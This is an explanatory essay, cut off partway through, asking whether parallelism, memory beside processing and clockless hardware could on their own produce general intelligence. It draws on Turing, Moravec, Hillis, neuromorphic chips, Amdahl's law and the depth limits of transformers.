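# Whether parallelism, memory and clockless hardware alone could yield general intelligence

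## What does the claim say, and what would prove it?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. Humans are the standard example, and the human brain works very differently from an ordinary computer. It does an enormous number of things at the same time, keeps its memories in the same tissue that does its computing, and has no central clock to keep its parts in step. Some people have inferred from these differences that a machine with enough of all three properties should be generally intelligent, or nearly so.

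### Computers and brains

An ordinary computer has a processor, the circuit that carries out instructions such as adding two numbers, and a memory, which holds both the numbers and the instructions. Engineers call this split the von Neumann architecture, after the mathematician John von Neumann. Its best-known weakness, the von Neumann bottleneck, is that data have to travel back and forth between the two parts, which takes time and energy. The computer also has a clock, an electrical signal that ticks at a fixed rate and sets when the circuits take their next step.

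A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other neurons. When those signals are strong enough, it emits a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its output fibre. Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses. Synapses differ in strength, and the brain seems to store much of what an animal has learned in those strengths, so the same junctions both hold memory and pass signals.

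An artificial neural network is a simplified version of this plan. It has many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, called its weight, that represents the strength of a synapse. A learning rule specifies how the weights change with experience. Training means applying the rule repeatedly, usually to a large number of examples, until the network does its task well. Because such a network is mathematical, it can run on any sort of computer. Neuromorphic hardware goes further by building the units and connections into its circuits.

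Engineers who work on neuromorphic hardware name the three properties together. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a review, lists massive parallelism, memory placed beside processing, and communication by asynchronous events rather than the clock-driven transfers of conventional digital systems. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) gives much the same list, but presents lower energy use for equivalent tasks, perhaps by orders of magnitude, as the main expected gain. Doing the same task on less power does not make a machine more intelligent. In *Analog Alchemy* (2024), a doctoral thesis on such hardware, Demirağ adopts spikes mainly for engineering reasons and says that their computational benefits "remain to be conclusively demonstrated".

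Versace and Chandler (2010), in *The Brain of a New Machine*, come nearer to the full claim. They wrote that researchers had long suspected that real artificial intelligence could not run on traditional hardware, with its "vast separation between memory and processing". They put their hopes in the memristor, a component whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it, so it can store something like a synapse's strength where the processing happens. But they do not seem to have expected the hardware to be enough. While HP built the chip, their team at Boston University was writing MoNETA, the brain models that were to do the recognising, reasoning and learning. They planned to test thousands of candidate brain designs and keep the best. They also conceded that a true artificial intelligence could in theory run on conventional hardware, though it would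 use a fantastic amount of power.

Other enthusiasts also stop short of claiming that hardware alone is enough. Elton (2016), in *Neuromorphic Chips*, praises the brain's parallelism and its lack of a synchronising clock, and sees brain-like chips as a plausible path to human-level AI. But he says this path requires much more than the right number of neurons and connections, including a cognitive architecture, meaning a set of interacting components and the pattern that connects them. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, was very optimistic about computing power, but still wrote that speed and memory, even in massively parallel neural nets, "will not automatically result in human-level intelligence". Hackaday (2014) raises the inference from parallel structure to intelligence only to question it.

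It is hard to find an author who argues that parallelism, memory and clockless hardware are together sufficient for general intelligence. The claim seems to combine an engineers' list of the brain's properties with an older line of thought about raw computing power and parallel machines, associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer designer Danny Hillis. It could still be true, so it should be stated carefully.

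### Sufficient, necessary, helpful

A condition is sufficient for a result if it guarantees the result, and necessary if the result cannot occur without it. Water is necessary for growing tomatoes but not sufficient, since watering bare gravel produces none. A greenhouse is neither necessary nor sufficient, but it helps because it lets tomatoes ripen earlier and grow in worse climates.

A single machine that had parallelism, memory and clockless hardware but lacked general intelligence would show that these properties are not sufficient for it, and a generally intelligent machine without them would show that they are not necessary. Measuring how much they help requires comparing machines with and without them.

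The human brain shows that parallelism, memory and clockless operation are compatible with general intelligence, but not that they are sufficient for it. The brain also has an evolved anatomy, a rich chemistry, a body and a couple of decades of upbringing, and one example cannot show which of all these factors made it intelligent.

Read strictly, the sufficiency claim is false. A designer could build a machine with a trillion clockless processors, each with its own memory, wired only to compute payrolls. The atmosphere also nearly has the three properties, since its parcels of air all act at the same time, carry their own temperature and moisture, and move without a clock, yet nobody expects it to be generally intelligent. A defender can reasonably reply that the parts must resemble neurons, or that their connections must change with use, but each reply adds a condition. The interesting question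 is how much must be added to the three properties to get general intelligence.

### Three readings

On the strong reading, enough hardware with the three properties would become generally intelligent without a designed learning method, if it were connected to the world and left to run. Evidence for this would be a machine that became generally intelligent even though nobody had planned its wiring or installed a rule for changing it. A very large machine of the same kind that did nothing of interest would count against the claim.

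The word "enough" makes the strong reading hard to test, because after any failure a defender can ask for a machine ten times larger. It is testable only if its defender names a size in advance. The obvious choice is the size of the human brain, which has about 100 billion neurons and, on Demirağ's figure, something like 10^15 synapses. If a machine of that size ran at the brain's speed and stayed inert, that would count heavily against the strong reading. Smaller machines can give weaker evidence. If ability shows no sign of growing as the hardware grows, there is little reason to expect it to appear at the next size up.

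The learning reading adds a simple general learning rule and plenty of experience to the hardware. Turing proposed part of this idea in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he considered how to program a computer to hold a conversation like a human being. He thought the task would need about a billion digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty workers might finish the job in fifty years. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he remarked, and he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

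Turing did not expect the first child machine to work. He also did not think rewards and punishments would be enough to teach it, because their number limits how much information a pupil can learn from them alone. He did not ask for any of the three properties. He had an ordinary digital computer in mind and thought it was probably already fast enough, because its parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

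The learning reading gains support if a simple rule yields ever more general ability as hardware and experience grow. It loses support if progress levels off, or if success turns out to depend on elaborate hand-designed structure. But even a clear success would not by itself show that the three properties were responsible. To test that, an experimenter would have to run the same rule on the same experience, with the same number of operations, on hardware with and without the property being tested. If both machines ended up equally able, the ability came from the learning, and the property saved time or power.

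The enabling reading is weaker still: hardware is the scarce ingredient, and once it exists, people or automated search will soon find the rest. Kurzweil's position fits this reading. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he calls the required hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and says engineers can learn the methods from the brain.

The enabling reading gains historical support when methods follow quickly on the arrival of powerful machines, or when old methods start to work on new machines with little change. Elton gives an example of the second pattern, noting that the core algorithms of neural networks date from the 1970s to the 1990s and that most practitioners credit their later popularity to hardware, especially graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. This is decent evidence that parallelism helps people find and use good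 methods, but not that clocklessness does, since GPUs have clocks. The reading would lose support if adequate hardware were available for decades while researchers still looked for a method. Testing it therefore requires a date for "soon", as well as a size for "enough".

### What an ordinary computer can imitate

A result in Turing's paper limits what anyone can claim under any of these readings. He considered discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. A table giving the next state for every present state and input describes such a machine completely. Every finite digital machine is of this type. Turing argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed and a suitable program can work through such a table, and can therefore mimic any discrete-state machine.

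An ordinary computer can imitate a parallel machine one step at a time. Suppose the parallel machine has N processors, each with a small memory of its own. The ordinary computer sets aside a region of its memory for each processor. To imitate one step, it goes through the processors in turn, works out from the old contents of the memories what each would do next, and writes the results into a second copy, so that no processor's new state affects a neighbour too early. After it has dealt with all N, the second copy becomes the current one. If the parallel machine needs T steps to answer a question, the ordinary computer needs about N × T steps, multiplied by some factor for overhead, to reach the same answer. The procedure works even if the parallel machine keeps its memory beside its processors, because the ordinary computer can treat that memory as another range of addresses.

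Clockless hardware is a little more complicated to simulate. Its neighbouring circuits trigger each other by exchanging signals, called a handshake, so there is no common step to imitate. The simulating program instead keeps a list of pending events in time order, handles the earliest, adds any new events it causes, and repeats. Where the order of two events depends on tiny physical delays, the program can pick the delays at random from the range found in the real hardware, and so reproduce one of the runs the real machine might have had.

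If a digital machine with all three properties were generally intelligent, an ordinary computer with enough memory would give the same answers but take longer, so none of the three is necessary in principle. Philosophers who disagree about most other questions in this area accept this. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, argues that no program by itself understands anything, but he says that a serial machine can compute any function that a parallel machine can. His larger conclusion is about understanding, so it does not bear on general intelligence as a matter of performance. Churchland and Churchland (1990), who argued against him in the same issue of *Scientific American* in *Could a Machine Think?*, accept that a standard digital computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time can compute any rule-governed function.

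The Churchlands nonetheless thought the conventional architecture was wrong for the job, partly because it was too slow. Computer simulations of vision took far longer than a real visual system takes, even though signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain.

"Sufficient time" could be impractically long. In 1992 Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and the Ricoh RN100, a specialised neural computer of the day, at 128 million, which made it about 150 million times slower. At that rate a twenty-year upbringing would take three billion years. Finding a good learning rule takes many experiments, and nobody could run even one that long.

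For digital hardware, then, the dispute is about speed, cost and ease of discovery, not about what a machine can compute. These still matter, because a factor of 150 million can determine whether a research programme is feasible or only a thought experiment.

### Could analogue hardware escape the argument?

The argument covers machines with discrete states. Analogue hardware computes with continuously varying quantities, such as voltages, so its defenders may say that the argument does not apply to it. Turing considered this objection in the case of the brain. He agreed that the nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine, and that a small error about the size of an impulse arriving at a neuron may make a large difference to the output. He replied with the example of a differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine. When asked for the value of π, it gives a slightly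 wrong answer. A digital computer could not predict exactly which answer, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

A defender would therefore have to show that intelligence depends on differences too fine for any practicable digital approximation, and that a machine that got them slightly wrong would perform worse, not merely differently. Showing that brains or analogue chips are continuous is not enough. Noise makes the stronger claim difficult to show, because it blurs nearby values in a physical device, which then cannot reliably use the difference between them. Demirağ reports that a single memristor typically stores between 3 and 5 bits, and cites work suggesting that a biological synapse has 26 distinguishable strengths, which is a little under 5 bits. Any digital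 computer can hold a five-bit number. A defender could still look for the necessary precision in the timing of spikes or the chemistry inside the cell, since these figures cover only stored strengths.

A defender who needs continuous physics has given up the claim that parallelism, local memory and the absence of a clock are enough, because continuous physics is a fourth property. Analogue and clockless designs often go together. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes analogue memristor cores that store and adjust synaptic weights without a clock signal. But it also describes digital cores that update asynchronously, so a machine without a shared clock can still be fully digital.

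## Who has argued that hardware is the missing ingredient?

The roboticist Hans Moravec was an early proponent of the view that hardware was the missing ingredient. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) complained that many leading AI researchers were looking for the laws of intelligence on hopelessly underpowered computers.

1. Intelligence evolved several times, in separate branches of the animal kingdom, so it cannot be so very hard to build.
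2. The computers in AI laboratories had about a millionth of the power of a human nervous system.
3. With enough power, crude methods work, and people can improve a crude method that works much faster than they can design a perfect one from first principles.
4. So the shortage of power was the main thing holding AI back, and researchers should deal with it first.

Moravec supported the first premise with examples from natural history. Octopuses belong to a different branch from the vertebrates, yet an octopus presented with a lobster in a corked fishbowl eventually pulled out the cork. Birds use other parts of the forebrain for what mammals do with the cortex. These cases suggest that intelligence is not a freak accident. But in all of them natural selection had a very long time to arrange the neurons, and Moravec himself noted that where biologists had traced the wiring, they found "efficient,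 clever" assemblies. The premise is about what selection can do with nervous tissue, so it does not support the strong reading, on which the wiring needs neither a designer nor selection.

### A million times too weak

Two estimates support the second premise, one of them based on vision. Moravec estimated that the human visual system performs about 10,000 simple operations a second, such as detecting edges, each on a whole image of a million points. A PDP-10, a typical computer at a major AI centre, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this factor to about 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

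The other estimate uses information theory. Moravec measured a machine's power by the variety of states it could be in a moment later. If it can move to any of N equally likely states in t seconds, its power is log₂(N)/t bits per second. He assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which either fires or does not in any given millisecond. That gives 2^(40 billion) possible next states, which is 40 billion bits per millisecond, or 40 × 10^12 bits per second.

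Each microsecond, a PDP-10 could combine any of 2^5 instructions with any of 2^4 accumulators (registers that hold working values) and any of 2^18 memory locations. This comes to 27 million bits per second. Moravec reduced it to 8.5 million because many orderings of the same instructions end in the same state. He then added a little for the disk and set an upper limit of 10^7. His estimate for the brain was 4 million times larger, a ratio he rounded to a million.

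By this measure of power, forty billion coins, each tossed a thousand times a second, would score the same as the brain. An unpredictable object need not do any computing, even if a perfectly predictable one does none. A machine could therefore reach 40 × 10^12 bits per second and have no intelligence.

The brain's figure is also an upper limit. A neuron reaches one bit per millisecond only if it fires in about half of all milliseconds, or 500 times a second. If neurons fired once a second on average, each would supply about 11 bits per second instead of 1,000, and the brain's total would fall to around 5 × 10^11. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because Moravec counted every neuron as an independent switch but credited the computer only with what its instructions could do. He pointed out that if engineers could rewire a processor's 100,000 switching devices for each new task, it would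 reach 10^12 bits per second. At that rate, the brain's advantage would fall from a factor of 4 million to a factor of 40.

### With enough power anything will fly

The argument depends most on the third premise, which Moravec defended mainly by analogy. Heavier-than-air flight was extremely difficult with an engine too weak for its weight. Given a strong enough engine, he said, a shingle will fly, and engineers can then learn about lift and turbulence from aeroplanes that fly badly. He thought AI was in the same position because brute-force solutions to most of its problems were already known and only the hardware to run them was missing.

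He gave no examples there of such solutions, and he himself described an obstacle to brute force: the number of designs to try usually grows exponentially with the number of parts. A million is about 2^20, so a million times more power allows only about twenty more yes-or-no choices in an exhaustive search. He proposed designing in stages, first making small assemblies and then combining them, so that the effort grows roughly in proportion to the number of stages. This is sensible, but somebody has to find the right stages, and power alone does not provide them.

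Moravec belongs with the enabling reading because he expected people to write the programs, in high-level languages such as Lisp and Algol. He expected experiments to weed out the bad schemes and crude early systems to help improve themselves. His plan does not involve clockless hardware, and the network he designed to carry messages between processors sends them in synchronised waves.

Moravec also estimated the price of human-equivalent computing power and how soon it would fall. In 1976 a thousand dollars bought a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, and he estimated that a million of these, costing a billion dollars, would match a brain. He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, so by about 1986 a million dollars would be enough. Prices had been falling tenfold every five years, but he expected the mass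 market for cheap processors to suddenly speed up the decline. At the old rate, the price would not have reached a million dollars until 1991.

Moravec's forecast can be checked against the Connection Machine, launched in 1986 by Thinking Machines, a company that Danny Hillis had co-founded. With 65,536 processors, it could read its memory at about 10^11 bits per second, according to Hillis (1988), in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*. Moravec used a different measure, but a PDP-10's memory speed can be compared with this figure. A PDP-10 moved one 36-bit word per microsecond, or about 3.6 × 10^7 bits per second, so the Connection Machine was equivalent to nearly 3,000 PDP-10s. Moravec had asked for a million, so the forecast was off by a factor of several hundred, whatever the machine cost.

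The missed date does not refute Moravec's argument, which is only that AI needed more computing power. But it means that nobody tested his premise about crude methods in the 1980s, because nobody had the power he wanted.

### Hillis and the Connection Machine

Hillis came to parallel computers because AI programs were too slow. He reported in *New Computer Architectures and Their Relationship to Physics* (1981) that a typical program held a few hundred facts and took minutes over decisions it should have made in seconds. With a few million facts it would take years. A faster serial computer would not help enough, because a signal needs about a nanosecond to cross a machine six inches wide, which limited the possible gain to less than a hundredfold. He proposed an array of perhaps a million cells, each with its own memory and processing hardware.

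In *Danny Hillis interview* (Thiel, 2016), Hillis told Thiel, who had been responsible for the machine's product design, that the company started from the premise that AI would require parallel computers. Many people thought they had proofs that parallel computers could never work well, but the brain persuaded him to ignore them. Its components are slow, but it has a great many of them, so he reasoned that many slow parts working together must be good enough for tasks like pattern recognition. His case rests on the modest premise that parallelism can deliver the necessary speed, which leaves open what the parts should compute.

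In his 1988 essay, Hillis considered the strong reading, that hardware alone could yield intelligence. He wrote that it would be very convenient if intelligence emerged from randomly connected neurons as snowflakes emerge from water molecules, because a builder could then hook up a large enough network and wait for it to start thinking. He called the idea "seductive" because it holds out the prospect of building intelligence without understanding it. But he rejected it as a practical approach because a builder can't learn from it how to make such a system or why it would work.

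He thought a little understanding could achieve a lot. In one of his examples, a program moves identical particles around a hexagonal grid, where they bounce off each other like billiard balls. Real molecules behave quite differently, yet the program produces realistic whirlpools and turbulence without anyone having to solve the equations of flow. Still, physicists who knew a lot about fluids had decided which features of a real fluid to keep, including conservation of energy. In his other example, he had used simulated evolution to breed programs for sorting numbers. They worked very well, though he did not understand them in detail. He admitted that if the experiment had failed, he would have had very little idea how to fix it.

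Hillis also guessed that a successful emergent system would not itself be intelligent, but that intelligence might grow in it once people had filled it with human knowledge, in something like the way they teach a child. His view is close to the learning reading, but he adds that the builder must understand at least some of the principles.

In the essay, Hillis used a rough estimate of what a person knows to calculate that human-like performance would need a memory bandwidth of about 10^11 bits per second. The Connection Machine already had that. He had warned that this measure was not sufficient on its own, and the machine's record supports him. Work with neural networks on the machine made some progress, and the company used to show it recognising objects such as a hammer and a pair of pliers, but Hillis told Thiel that the results were "pretty crude".

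By 2016 he had a much larger machine in mind. In Web of Stories' *AI and why I built the Connection Machine*, he says he raised the feasible number of artificial neurons by a factor of perhaps 10,000 but was still short by another factor of a thousand or a million. It is hard to say how much hardware is "enough", because the machine was big enough by one measure in 1988 and looked far too small only after the results were in.

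Even so, later events support Hillis quite well. Researchers eventually ran neural networks on large groups of GPUs, thousands of times faster than the biggest Connection Machines, and the networks learned to recognise faces and tell cats from dogs. Hillis told Web of Stories that they used pretty much the algorithms people had imagined in the 1950s and 1960s. He may be dating the algorithms too early, since Elton gives later dates, but on either dating they existed years before the hardware they needed. They also needed data, which Hillis says had become much more available.

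The Connection Machine was parallel but otherwise not very brain-like. It broadcast one operation to all its processors, and each applied it to its own piece of data. Hillis describes GPUs as little Connection Machines because they do the same. Like Elton's example, his evidence therefore supports parallelism but not clocklessness. He also limited his claim to pattern recognition, which he told Thiel was more or less solved for anyone with a big enough computer. He did not think pattern recognition was all of intelligence, and he put reasoning through chains of facts in a separate category.

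### MoNETA and the memristor

Versace and Chandler drew a very different lesson from the history of computing power. They concluded that the machines had the wrong architecture, and wrote that "function is hopeless without form". In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by evaluating 200 million moves a second. Ten years later a chip the size of a thumbnail had as much processing power, but in their view AI was no closer. Driverless cars in a 2007 contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, still had trouble with rocks the size of a breadbox. If Moravec was right that enough power makes crude methods work, ten years of rapid growth in power should have brought more progress than that.

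Versace and Chandler compare how a computer and a brain change the strength of a synapse. In a simulation on an ordinary computer, that strength is stored in main memory, so the processor must package a signal and send it 2 to 10 centimetres to the right memory location. A rat neuron may have 8,000 synapses, and the computer must repeat this for every synapse of every neuron to simulate one millisecond of activity. A brain avoids the trip because each synapse does part of the computing as the signal passes through it. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, whereas Versace and Chandler thought a supercomputer would need its own power plant to do the same work.

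This is a good argument about energy and size, which matter a great deal for a robot that has to carry its brain around. But it justifies "hopeless" only if the intelligence is unobtainable in any other form, and the authors' own concession about conventional hardware rules that out. They also named the lack of a unified theory of the brain as the most important obstacle to a general-purpose design, and a memristor does not directly solve that problem. Their case therefore depends on the enabling reading, in which the brain models were nearly ready and the planned search would finish them once efficient hardware existed.

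MoNETA's developers predicted that powerful brain-like systems would run on cheap, common hardware within five years. The plan for a cortex-scale machine called for 10,000 chips with 10^10 artificial neurons and 10^14 synapses, using one kilowatt of power. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *MoNETA a mind made from memristors* liked the prospect of better vision and motion-control processors for robots, but dismissed any suggestion of general AI as "press-release hyperbole".

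The brain models made some progress. The article had proposed testing them on a standard task for rats, which learn to swim to a hidden platform. In 2011, according to Bostonia, Boston University's magazine, a simulated animal with a rodent-sized brain learned to find dry ground in a virtual tub of water without being explicitly programmed with the solution. Bostonia also credits the laboratory with assembling networks of memristors, but the animal and the tub were both simulated, and this does not seem to have depended on the special chip.

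The Next Platform reports that HP's memristor was late to market and that IBM carried SyNAPSE, the DARPA programme behind MoNETA, through several phases of development. *Never-never chip tech Memristor shuffles closer to death row* (2016), a comment piece in The Register, concluded that HP could not realistically turn the memristor into a product. Other groups continued to work with memristors, as Demirağ's 2024 thesis shows.

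Versace meanwhile built up a company, Neurala. NASA had read the MoNETA article and asked for software that could steer a Mars rover with a cheap camera and a single GPU. More than six years later, IEEE Spectrum's *Deep Learning AI for NASA Powers Earth Robots* described the resulting deep-learning system, which could recognize pedestrians, cars and cyclists using the kind of chip found in smartphones. The company's software was "hardware agnostic" and ran on standard processors from several manufacturers. According to a 2024 article on Versace's own site, the technology was used to monitor conveyor belts in factories. The technology entered the Space Technology Hall of Fame in 2026.

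The prediction about cheap, common hardware partly came true, but the hardware was conventional and the intelligence was much narrower than a rat's. HP does not appear to have built the memristor machine at anything like the planned scale, so its absence is weak evidence about what such a machine could do. The team's later work is better evidence for a smaller point, that useful brain-inspired software could be built without the machine.

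### Hardware that assembles itself

Rager and Webster come closest to the full claim in a LessWrong post, where they write that "brain-like features bias hardware towards intelligence at scale". Their example is a network of nanowires whose connections nobody arranges. When a drop of liquid containing the wires is placed on an insulating surface, they settle into a tangle that is different every time. Each junction where two wires cross acts as a memristor. The network is parallel, stores memory where the signals flow, and needs no clock. If hardware with these three properties could become intelligent without a designer, nanowire networks would be a natural place to look.

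Nanowire networks have performed image recognition through a technique called reservoir computing, in which an experimenter feeds signals into the network and treats it as a black box inside a larger prediction program. The networks seem to process information best at an intermediate resistance, where signals neither die out at once nor set off an avalanche through the whole network. Rager and Webster suggest that this balance, known as criticality, may indicate intelligence, though they accept that the relation between the two is unclear.

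Other facts in the post make the networks look much less promising. Their memory is mostly short-term. Nobody can yet control how they rewire themselves well enough to train them by rewiring alone, which Rager and Webster call the main bottleneck. They expect a separate digital computer to train the network by feeding it adjustable signals along with the data and using a standard learning algorithm to find the settings that give the best answers. The computer would then be disconnected. The learning method would come from outside the network and run on the kind of machine that the nanowires are supposed to improve on. Despite its opening slogan, the post therefore fits the learning reading better than the strong one.

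Rager and Webster first say that brain-like hardware has built-in capacities for processing information, then restate this as a bias towards intelligence. The claim depends partly on that change of wording, since a thermostat also processes information. Their argument rests on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that basic AI models develop general and sophisticated behaviour when people make them much larger. They want safety researchers to start studying neuromorphic hardware in case the same thing happens there, which is a reasonable precaution. But the scaling research they cite concerns large language models, which are software networks that learn from enormous amounts of text. The people who enlarged those networks had a training method that worked, and making a nanowire network larger would not provide one.

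## What can many processors do that one cannot?

Moravec and Hillis both wanted more processing power because the computers of their day were too slow. One processor with enough memory can eventually compute anything that a million can, so extra processors only save time, and how much they save depends on how far the job can be divided. A hundred cooks can peel a hundred potatoes in the time one cook takes to peel one, but they can't bake a loaf a hundred times faster.

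### Work and depth

Computer scientists represent a computation as a graph. *The Work-Span Cost Model* (Westrick, 2025) uses a point for each instruction and an arrow from one instruction to another when the second has to wait for the first. The total work, W, is the number of points. The serial depth, D, is the number of points on the longest chain of arrows.

Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. If a processor adds each number to a running total, each addition depends on the one before, so W and D are both 1,023. A parallel machine can instead add the numbers in pairs, doing 512 additions at once, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. W is still 1,023 but D is 10, so depth depends on the method as well as the problem.

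Brent's theorem of 1974, which Pollett (2015), in *More Multithreaded algorithms*, states and proves, gives the time that p processors need. If no processor sits idle while an instruction is ready for it, the number of steps is at most

W/p + D.

The proof has two cases. A step that keeps all p processors busy completes p units of work, so there are at most W/p such steps. In any other step, fewer instructions are ready than there are processors, so the machine carries out all of them. This shortens the longest remaining chain by one, which can happen at most D times.

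Suppose a computation has W = 10^15 and D = 10^9, and each processor performs a billion steps per second.

| Processors | Brent's bound, in steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^15 | about 12 days |
| 1,000 | about 10^12 | about 17 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 2 × 10^9 | 2 seconds |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 10^9 | about 1 second |
| Unlimited | 10^9 | 1 second |

A million processors cut the bound on the running time from twelve days to two seconds. Adding more can at most halve that bound, because the chain of a billion steps remains. The gains start to level off when p is about W/D, which is a million here. These figures are optimistic, since the theorem assumes an ideal computer whose processors exchange results without delay.

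### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, used a similar argument against parallel machines. He reported that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were for housekeeping, such as managing data, and that this work appeared to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose system might halve this share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. Housekeeping alone would then limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

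His paper contained no equation, but other people later turned the argument into Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of the running time on one processor is strictly serial, then N processors give

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If 1% of a program's work must be done serially, 1,024 processors run the program about 91 times faster than one processor does, and a million run it 99.99 times faster. The speed-up stays below 100 times however many processors are added.

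Gustafson (1988) replied in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* with results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. His team's simulations of stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow achieved speed-ups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016. He gave the serial share of these programs as 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula allows speed-ups of only about 110 to 200.

Gustafson's explanation was that people with a bigger machine usually take on a bigger problem. An engineer with more processors uses a finer grid, so the parallel part grows while loading the program takes about as long as before. He therefore held the running time fixed and asked how much longer one processor would need for the enlarged job. If the parallel machine has N processors and spends a share s′ of its time on serial work, the speed-up is N − (N − 1)s′, or about 1,014 when N is 1,024 and s′ is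 1%.

The Sandia result did not disprove Amdahl's law, although some articles suggested that it had. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) describes those articles and says that major newspapers reported the result as a breakthrough. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Gustafson measured the serial share against the running time on the parallel machine. A serial share of 0.8% measured this way is less than 0.001% of the running time on one processor, and with that figure Amdahl's formula also gives a speed-up of about 1,016.

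Both arguments apply to a would-be intelligent machine. Giving it a larger network or more examples enlarges the parallel part, as Gustafson describes. But if the machine has to answer a particular question that requires a long chain of steps, the problem has a fixed size and Amdahl's limit applies.

### The hundred-step argument

The brain seems to show that a short chain of steps can be enough for some difficult tasks. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs and pass on a result, yet people recognise a familiar face or word in about half a second. In the early 1980s the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard concluded that if each step takes 5 milliseconds, half a second has room for only a hundred steps in a row.

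*Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* contrasts this "hundred-step-rule" with the best AI programs for the same tasks, which needed millions of steps and were much less general. The timing alone shows only that recognition takes few sequential steps. If it also takes a lot of computation, as the programs' millions of steps suggest, the brain must do many operations at once. It has enough neurons for this, since 10^11 neurons, each updating a hundred times, could perform 10^13 updates in that half second.

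The same work adds that a neuron can send only a few bits to another in the time available, so it can't transmit a complex structure directly. The critical information has to be in the connections, which is why the work calls such models "connectionist". This is a reason to keep memory in the wiring as well as to use many processors.

The brain may have time for even fewer than a hundred steps in sequence. Treves, Rolls and Simmen (1997) noted that a neuron can provide most of its information about a face within a few tens of milliseconds. Their analysis of a model memory network indicated that feedback between its neurons could still contribute in that time. So the rule limits the number of sequential steps but doesn't exclude feedback.

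It also explains a brain's need for parallelism better than a computer's. A processor that performs a billion steps per second can perform 500 million in half a second, so 20,000 of them could perform 10^13 updates in that time if each update took one step. This underestimates the number of processors needed, because a neuron has thousands of synapses and updating it would take more than one step, but it shows that faster parts can replace many slow ones.

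The argument covers only tasks that people do quickly. At 5 milliseconds a step, a chess player who thinks for twenty minutes has time for 240,000 steps in a row, and a mathematician who works for an hour has time for 720,000. The argument doesn't imply that a larger brain would let them do the same thinking in a hundred steps. Thomas and McClelland (2022), in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, claim only that large networks of simple elements solve "some complex tasks" in a modest number of sequential steps.

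Human behaviour also looks serial. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates its information rate at about 10 bits per second, while the senses can take in around a hundred million times as much. The paper describes it as largely unexplained that a person does one thing at a time when the senses process thousands of items in parallel. A lot of parallel work could go into each bit, so slow output doesn't prove that the thinking behind it is serial. But it is a reason to doubt that parallelism alone accounts for the brain's intelligence.

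### Problems that seem to need a long chain

Some problems seem to require great depth whatever the method. Complexity theorists, who study how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, put a problem in the class P if one processor can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. They regard a problem as efficiently parallel if the depth can grow no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of n while the number of processors stays below a fixed power of n. For an input of a million items, the square of the base-2 logarithm is only about 400.

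The P-complete problems are the hardest problems in P to solve in parallel. An efficient parallel procedure can translate any problem in P into any P-complete problem, so an efficient parallel method for one P-complete problem would yield one for every problem in P. Most theorists think such a method is very unlikely to exist, but nobody has proved it impossible.

The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find a circuit's output given a diagram of its logic gates and the values of its inputs. The obvious method is to evaluate each gate after the gates that feed it. Each step is trivial, but there seems to be no general way to skip ahead.

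*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, Rule 110. It starts with a row of cells, each 0 or 1. Eight rules determine each cell in the next row from the three cells above it. Predicting a cell many rows down is P-complete, so there is probably no general shortcut that reduces the depth to a power of the logarithm of the input size.

Parallelism can still help a lot with such a problem. To find one cell in the millionth row, a program may have to calculate about a trillion earlier cells, but it can calculate all the cells in a row at once. A million processors would need at most about two million steps instead of a trillion. P-completeness is a reason to expect that nobody will reduce this to a few hundred steps.

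In principle, many processors could avoid computing the steps one after another by trying every possible sequence of intermediate results at once and keeping the consistent one. Fifty yes-or-no results have about 10^15 possible sequences, which a very large machine might be able to check. Three hundred such results have about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

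These limits apply to the transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. A transformer does this in a series of layers. Each layer uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in the text, and it processes all positions at the same time, which suits GPUs very well. But the number of layers, and so the depth of one pass, stays the same however long or difficult the question is.

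Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass. They assumed that the number of bits in each internal value grows only as the logarithm of the input length, which is fairly realistic. Under that assumption, a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can imitate the transformer if its gates can test whether at least a given number of their inputs are on. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC0. If TC0 is smaller than P, as theorists generally believe, one pass cannot exactly solve every case of a P-complete problem, such as the systems of linear equations the paper discusses.

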